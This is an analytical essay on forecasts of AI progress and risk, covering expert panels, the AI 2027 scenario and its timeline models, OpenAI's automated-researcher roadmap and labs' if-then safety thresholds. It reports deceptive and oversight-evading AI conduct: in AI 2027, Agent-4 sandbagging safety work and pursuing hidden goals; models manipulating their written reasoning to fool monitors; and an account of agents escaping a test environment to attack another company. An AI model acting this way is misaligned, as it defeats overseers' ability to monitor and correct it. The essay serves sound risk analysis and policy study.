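The same error can make a safeguard look less worthwhile than it is. In the scenario about non-experts, the safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in the year. An official who thought the scenario had a 10% chance would count only 85, and might decide that the safeguards were not worthwhile. A better plan would be to agree on the safeguards in advance and introduce them when tests show that the ability is close.

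The conditional figure of 1.5% may not measure how much danger the tested ability itself adds. If AI matches virologists by early 2026, it is probably advancing faster in other ways too, and forecasters may raise their risk estimates for that reason. The figure also depends on whether success in a written test translates into practical help, and the institute soon had some evidence about that.

### A trial that forecasters misjudged in the other direction

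In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. It assigned some of them at random to use AI models as well as the internet, and the others to use the internet alone. While the trial was under way, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), compare their medians with the result:

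| Group | With internet only | With internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters who had underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks overestimated what it would do in a laboratory. The superforecasters' laboratory forecasts were the most accurate and the virologists' were the least, although the groups were small and the ranking could be partly luck. The superforecasters tended to expect little change, which made their forecasts less accurate for the benchmarks but more accurate for the laboratory.

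The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help at all. The percentages amount to about five successful novices in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

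The starting figure of 0.3% is surprising because AI had already matched the virologists on the earlier test by the time of this survey, and the conditional forecast implied a risk of about 1.5% in that case. This survey asked different people a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and some of them may have taken existing safeguards into account. But their answers suggest that the 1.5% was less stable than the calculation assumes, because people saw more risk when they imagined AI passing the test than others did after it had passed.

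The trial's success rate may be a better condition for a forecast than the test score, because it measures what people can do with AI's help. The institute asked its forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. In that scenario, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, roughly double the original figure. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were actually repeated in 2026.

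### The expert panel up to 2026

The tournament collected forecasts only once, and progress in AI soon made them out of date. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Repeated surveys let the institute see whether people learn from their mistakes.

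So far events have often run ahead of the panel:

| Subject | Experts' forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on a coding benchmark | 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | A model reached 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | A model reached 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It shows the clearer forecasting error, because AI made in a few months the progress that experts had expected to take about five years.

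The task lengths come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts already expected it to more than double within the year, and it doubled before the survey closed.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panellists modestly raised their ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, they thought it as likely as not to happen by 2047, which implies about a 40% chance overall by that year. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070,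 under a different definition.

Asking forecasters how the panel will vote makes a question scorable but can change its meaning. The blogger titotal pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. One early question asked what share of panellists would later choose each description of AI progress, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose everyone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and will recognise it if it comes. The share who later choose it will be either 0% or 100%, so a forecaster naming the most likely result should answer 0%. The institute corrected the wording of its report but said its main findings still held.

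In May and June 2026 the panel returned to catastrophe, with the same definition as in 2022. The institute asked for estimates under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians:

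| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This design separates estimates of harm from estimates of the speed of progress, which forecasters have repeatedly misjudged. Readers can supply their own probability of rapid progress and change it later. If all other progress counts as slow, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk by 2100 of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%, and a 60% chance gives 6.8%. The 2100 figures still rest on judgment, and the institute has no results to check them against.

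The panel's questions can also exclude events that matter for policy. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

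### Whether anyone can learn to forecast rare catastrophes

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who expect new technologies to spread slowly, think governments should not base policy on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability needs some basis that a sceptic could accept. Car insurers, for example, have records of similar drivers. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid wiping out humanity, but they can count small impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar cases and no comparable theory.

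Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

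This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. It doesn't favour low estimates, though Narayanan and Kapoor partly use it that way. They conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an event with no track record. They also say that if any forecasts deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that subject experts predict worse. A year later, the institute's scores showed that the superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI.

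Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where people can check the answers. Since 2022, forecasters have often gotten these wrong too, but the mistakes become clear within a few years, so the panel can adjust.

The tournament's organisers had acknowledged the lack of feedback before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock proposed to keep scoring people on short-term questions and to add measures that don't depend on the outcome, such as reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict one another's views. In the tournament, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe.

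That result is hard to interpret. The superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known from earlier tournaments. The method also fails when a whole group shares a mistake. In 2022, someone who perfectly predicted the other superforecasters' views on the Mathematical Olympiad would have scored highly for an answer that turned out badly wrong. Karger and Tetlock's evidence for the method comes from questions where hard work brought people closer to the truth, and nobody knows whether it does so on questions about extinction.

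Another reply is to look for near-term events that could warn of later disasters, which Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute proposed to study after the tournament. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. One side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They searched for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point, leaving most of the disagreement in place.

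Smaller disasters should provide more feedback because they are more likely. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. If such an event occurs, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031, or about a 15% chance overall. Most likely, no such event will have happened by then, and that result would barely distinguish a forecaster who had said 15% from one who had said 5%.

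## The AI 2027 scenario and its dated predictions

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes month by month how an AI catastrophe could happen, which the experts on the forecasting panel did not have to do when they estimated the probability of one. The scenario involves a series of AI systems that did not exist when the project published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In August 2021, Kokotajlo had written a simpler scenario that correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and US controls on chip exports. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the project to produce a sequel.

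The authors wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped the first version and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

### From automated coding to two endings

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps to build the next. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which is progress that comes from better training methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

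| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Large teams of Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

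In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast. This only quadruples the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December 2027.

The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains its models. It mostly rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks and can check their honesty only in narrow areas, so elsewhere they learn to look honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it plans to build a successor that serves them. In September, researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. A whistleblower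 leaks the researchers' memo in October.

When a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, China has already stolen Agent-2, and China's leading developer is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, and in mid-2030 that system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote second, humans remain in control. The project does not recommend either path as policy.

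### METR's measure of task length

The scenario's dates depend heavily on when AI could do all of an AI company's coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls such an AI a "superhuman coder". To meet its definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

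Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then works out how a model's success rate changes with the time people take. A model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, however long the model itself takes. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The few results since the start of 2024 suggested a doubling every three or four months, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months.

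If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

The best model in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 hours, or a month and a half of work. That is 1,000 times as long, or ten doublings, which would take 70 months at seven months per doubling or 45 months at 4.5.

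Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 40 to 45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and so on, and *n* doublings would take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. For ten doublings that is 29 months. Lifland thought the necessary horizon on METR's tasks was much longer, with a median of ten years of work, or 20,000 hours. The choices lead to very different dates:

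| Growth from March 2025 | 250 hours reached | 20,000 hours reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doubling every 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| A doubling every 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |

This is a simplified version. The full model also accounted for the AI's cost and speed, unreleased AI models, and AI's contribution to research.

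The other model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts had up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would roughly match the best human score, and then how long it would take to master what the tests leave out, such as enormous codebases, vague instructions and work without instant feedback. Lifland's median estimates for seven such gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the forecasting company FutureSearch's add up to about 75.

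After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median for a superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. All three thought the coder would probably arrive later than in the scenario. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was only their most likely single year, and they added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to make this clear.

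### What critics found in the model

With the shrinking doublings in the table, the total time can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by December 2028. The formula also makes AI's present ability nearly irrelevant to the forecast. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching 250 hours would take only seven months longer, compared with 27 months longer with steady doublings.

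*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) made this curve one of its main targets. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, reports that its author had also found the curve suspicious and had given it a probability of about zero when trying out the code.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave an argument for accelerating growth. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two, because the skills of planning and correcting mistakes carry over. An AI that had fully mastered those skills might handle a task of any length, so an infinite horizon is not absurd in itself. But the argument does not support 10% over 3%, and the predicted date depends on that number. Lifland replied to the point about 15 seconds that anyone who starts from a much lower horizon should also think accelerating growth less likely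 at that stage.

He had already revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to suggestions from Peter Johnson. The new version made accelerating growth more likely as horizons lengthen and handled diminishing returns to research better. It moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the RE-Bench model. In June, titotal wrote that most of the objections still stood. Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

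In December 2025 the AI 2027 team also disclosed a bug in its code, which had overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the code used a factor of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early.

Corrections of 9 to 18 months matter a great deal to a story that assigns events to particular months, but much less to the claim that such AI could arrive within about ten years, which FutureSearch's forecasters also accepted. They disagreed mainly about what happens outside the tests. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which sets out their reasoning, points to the work of deciding which approach to try and how to divide a project among a team of agents. It adds that forecasters working inside a model find it hard to consider every factor.

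*Comments on AI 2027* raises a related objection to the RE-Bench model, which is that people have repeatedly discovered new gaps once AI had closed the old ones. One reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, though people once thought of chess the way some now think of coding tests. I find the objection a persuasive reason for a later median, but it doesn't show how much later the median should be. Lifland and Jurkovic had included an allowance for unknown gaps, which Lifland put at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at about 15.

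### Measurements since publication

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, now uses a larger set of tasks. *METR time horizons* puts growth in that length since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The original rate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year.

At the 80% success rate, the record rose from 15 minutes in March 2025 to 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026. It doubled roughly every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If that rate continued, the record would reach 250 hours in about June 2028.

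Horizons at a 50% success rate are longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its author's earlier forecast of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated 14.5 hours for that model and then corrected the figure, and that an early Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. That is near the limit of what METR can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the highest estimates rest on few tasks, and people had often guessed their lengths rather than timed them.

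Partly for this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) no longer relied on horizons alone and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It also changed the milestone to an "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that it would be 20 at the new milestone, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. For uplift minus one to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

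The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is its value for the present uplift from AI. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put it at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast date from May 2029 to September 2027.

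The forecasters tried a third method based on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked inputs that fit their existing views.

### Scoring the measurable predictions

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the story with what had happened. These were some of the clearest results:

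| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI 2027 team thought computing power was mostly on schedule, although probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out before the scenario. They thought AI's contribution to research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

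For each quantity, they calculated a pace by dividing the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed. The benchmark started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, a pace of about 20%. They put the overall pace at about 65%. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, it would take 49 months, until May 2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the date to mid-2030.

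The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

Later gradings were more favourable. In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in what they counted, because the August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one of the worst misses. An outside grader with a fixed list of predictions would avoid this problem.

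One year of accurate predictions proves little, as the time horizon shows. At the start of 2026, it was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But growth accelerates in that simulation, and the time horizon reaches about three weeks of work, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. From 3.1 hours in May, it would reach only about 12 hours by then if it doubled every four months, and less than 50 if it doubled every two. In the scenario, the leading company also reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026, and AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year.

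METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that surpasses human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

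However, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24. In the scenario, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026. Algorithms supply half of all progress there, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.25. The low end of METR's range would therefore put Anthropic more than six months behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

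The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision is a good habit, but swings of a year or more within a few months suggest that no single date deserves much confidence.

### Claims about goals and politics

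A prediction about revenue can be partly met, for example at 75% of the predicted pace, but a predicted event such as a coup or a theft either happens or doesn't. The clearest political prediction so far was that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would start merging its AI companies' research and build a huge protected computing site. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that this had apparently not happened. They thought the scenario was about right in predicting that China's best models would be six months behind, since one index put the gap at seven months. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario.

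The predictions about AI systems' goals are even harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the passages on OpenBrain's early training and found them accurate, but admitted that much of what they describe was already true at the time of writing. Observers might never agree on the predictions about later models, for a reason that appears in the scenario itself. As Agent-3's training continues, researchers catch it lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. If a real model behaved the same way in 2027, both supporters and critics of the scenario could claim that the evidence fitted their view.

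Success on the early numbers is also weak support for the scenario's prediction about deception. AI 2027 describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because they came largely from extending straight trend lines. A correct revenue forecast shows that the forecasters understood the market for AI, but it is almost no evidence about whether a model trained on research tasks would try to deceive its makers.

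### What a detailed scenario is good for

Each condition added to a scenario makes the whole less likely, as with DARPA's milestones, but people tend to think a detailed story is more likely because it is easier to imagine. A reader might give a 30% chance to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within a year, a 40% chance that it has hostile goals, and a 50% chance that its developer sees warning signs and carries on. If each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 3%, and including the theft, the vote or the treaty would lower it further. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each is unlikely.

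An AI catastrophe could come in another year or by another route, so the 3% is not the chance of one. Readers would be equally mistaken to reject the story because it is improbable or to believe it because it is vivid.

The detail is useful mainly because readers can find the scenario's assumptions and see what depends on them. For example, in AI 2027, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in readable text by about April 2027 and use long strings of numbers instead. AI 2027 says that if models still reason mostly in honest English when they automate AI research, people will notice hidden aims much more easily and the outlook will be better. A regulator could therefore watch for whether models still reason in readable text. Likewise, the committee keeps Agent-4 running because China is two months behind, and China gets that close only by stealing Agent-2. The argument for continuing would be much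 weaker with a one-year lead, so the scenario supports protecting models from theft even if its dates are wrong.

The scenario also suggests how long people would have to act under the Collingridge dilemma. In its race ending, "AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. By then, officials depend on Agent-5 so much that losing it would feel like working without a laptop. That is nine months after the first superhuman coder and about three months after the first strong evidence of deception. By comparison, people had decades to notice what cars were doing to cities. If "AI 2027" is even roughly right about the speed, work on a law that takes a year to pass would have to begin before the evidence for it existed.

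A deliberate slowdown could make the scenario a self-defeating forecast. Since August 2026 the authors have made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown would not count against them. This is fair, because they are forecasting technology, not policy. But if governments or companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score the predicted dates.

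## OpenAI's roadmap to an automated AI researcher

OpenAI has set dates for building automated AI researchers like the fictional ones in "AI 2027". In a livestream on 28 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced goals of building an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that the second system was meant to run research projects by itself.

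The roadmap did not define success. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI wanted to build a true automated researcher "and define what that means" rather than look for a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfied everyone. The first goal was clearer by March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern was supposed to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. For the second goal, Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

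If such a system worked, each model could help build the next, as in "AI 2027". AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It could speed up work on both safety and capabilities, but people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes between models.

### The intern arrives

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result. The point is fair, although OpenAI did not invent the few-day standard after the fact, since Heaven had reported it six months before the announcement.

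The definition is also easy to meet because, like DARPA's 1983 speech goals, it specifies no error rate, and because it sets no limit on how much help the machine may receive. OpenAI found that its agents were succeeding at more of the tasks researchers gave them than in January. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

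OpenAI's most quoted figure is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counted an agent-workday as eight hours of an agent running. If a researcher leaves four agents running for eight hours and three of them pursue a dead end, that still counts as four agent-workdays. So the figure doesn't show more than three days of research output for each human day, which is how *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, because an agent may write in ten minutes a program that would take a person all day.

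Individuals probably also differ widely from the average. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who maintain the computers.

OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and because experiments need computing power. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than before.

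According to the announcement, some teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came during 2026 because agents could usually fix the problem, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is how entrenchment begins in Collingridge's sense, because the change becomes harder to reverse: if OpenAI later had to work without its agents, it would first have to rebuild the human support they had replaced.

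OpenAI also admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with systems that reliably follow human intentions. In an essay published the same day and summarised by Kahn, Pachocki explained part of the difficulty. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but the newest models can manipulate that text and can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. Pachocki still thought the need to build defences against dangerous AI was a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, but he thought no company had solved these problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

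### If-then commitments

Nobody can test the system planned for March 2028, so developers test the models they have and promise safeguards that depend on the results. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes such promises as "if-then" commitments, which require the developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model passes a capability threshold. For a commitment to work, the developer needs to name a dangerous ability, choose a test for it, leave a safety margin and specify the safeguard.

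The margin is necessary because safeguards take time to build and abilities grow in the meantime. Suppose a developer believes that an AI able to complete 100-hour research tasks would be dangerous without a new monitoring system. Let *D* be that dangerous level, *L* the time needed to build the safeguard, *T* the time between tests and *d* the time in which the length of tasks doubles. The developer should start building when a model reaches

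*W* = *D* / 2^((*L* + *T*)/*d*)

If the safeguard takes six months and tests take place every two months, the developer must allow for eight months. If task length doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the warning level is 100/4, or 25 hours.

AI that speeds up AI research shortens *d*, which makes this calculation much less stable. If the doubling time falls to two months, eight months contain four doublings and the warning level should be about 6 hours. A developer who kept the old level of 25 hours would have at most four months before models reached 100 hours, and as little as two if models had passed 25 hours just after a test. Both are too short for a six-month job. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to any fixed warning level that a developer sets from past growth.

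OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, has two levels for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, and the company soon concluded that it "cannot rule out" this possibility. That standard is cautious because it does not require proof of danger.

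In the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research environments, the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. Together these percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the threshold mostly shifted training to other models rather than reducing it.

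OpenAI had paused training more broadly in July, after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The pause came after the kind of attack that thresholds are supposed to prevent.

### Two companies' thresholds for AI research

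Both OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they put them in different places:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early level | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No separate level in the current policy |
| Automation | Critical: an agent that surpasses human research scientists | A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
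| Speed | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected |

In each of the last two rows, meeting one condition is enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI did not say in its September announcement whether the intern had reached its High level for AI research, although its descriptions of the intern and that level sound similar.

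*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out several qualifications to Anthropic's rule on speed. A doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would make in two at the baseline, which is different from doubling each researcher's productivity. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The rule also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

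OpenAI's speed condition is much harder to meet and would give a late warning. If progress reached five times the 2024 rate, a company that took three months to confirm the change would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate in that time. OpenAI's other condition, an agent better than human research scientists, is meant to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has not explained how such an agent would differ from present systems, which already surpass people at some narrow tasks.

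The consequences also differ. OpenAI's policy requires the company to stop development if a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is lower, but the company does not promise to stop development when a model reaches it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company instead commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what it intends to achieve in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. According to Zinner, these plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests.

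If crossing the threshold has a strict consequence, a company has a reason to set the threshold high or to interpret the evidence as falling just below it. A milder consequence would make the crossing easier to admit but would also protect people less.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, the organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, published an outside assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

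METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025, and the result depended heavily on how it did so:

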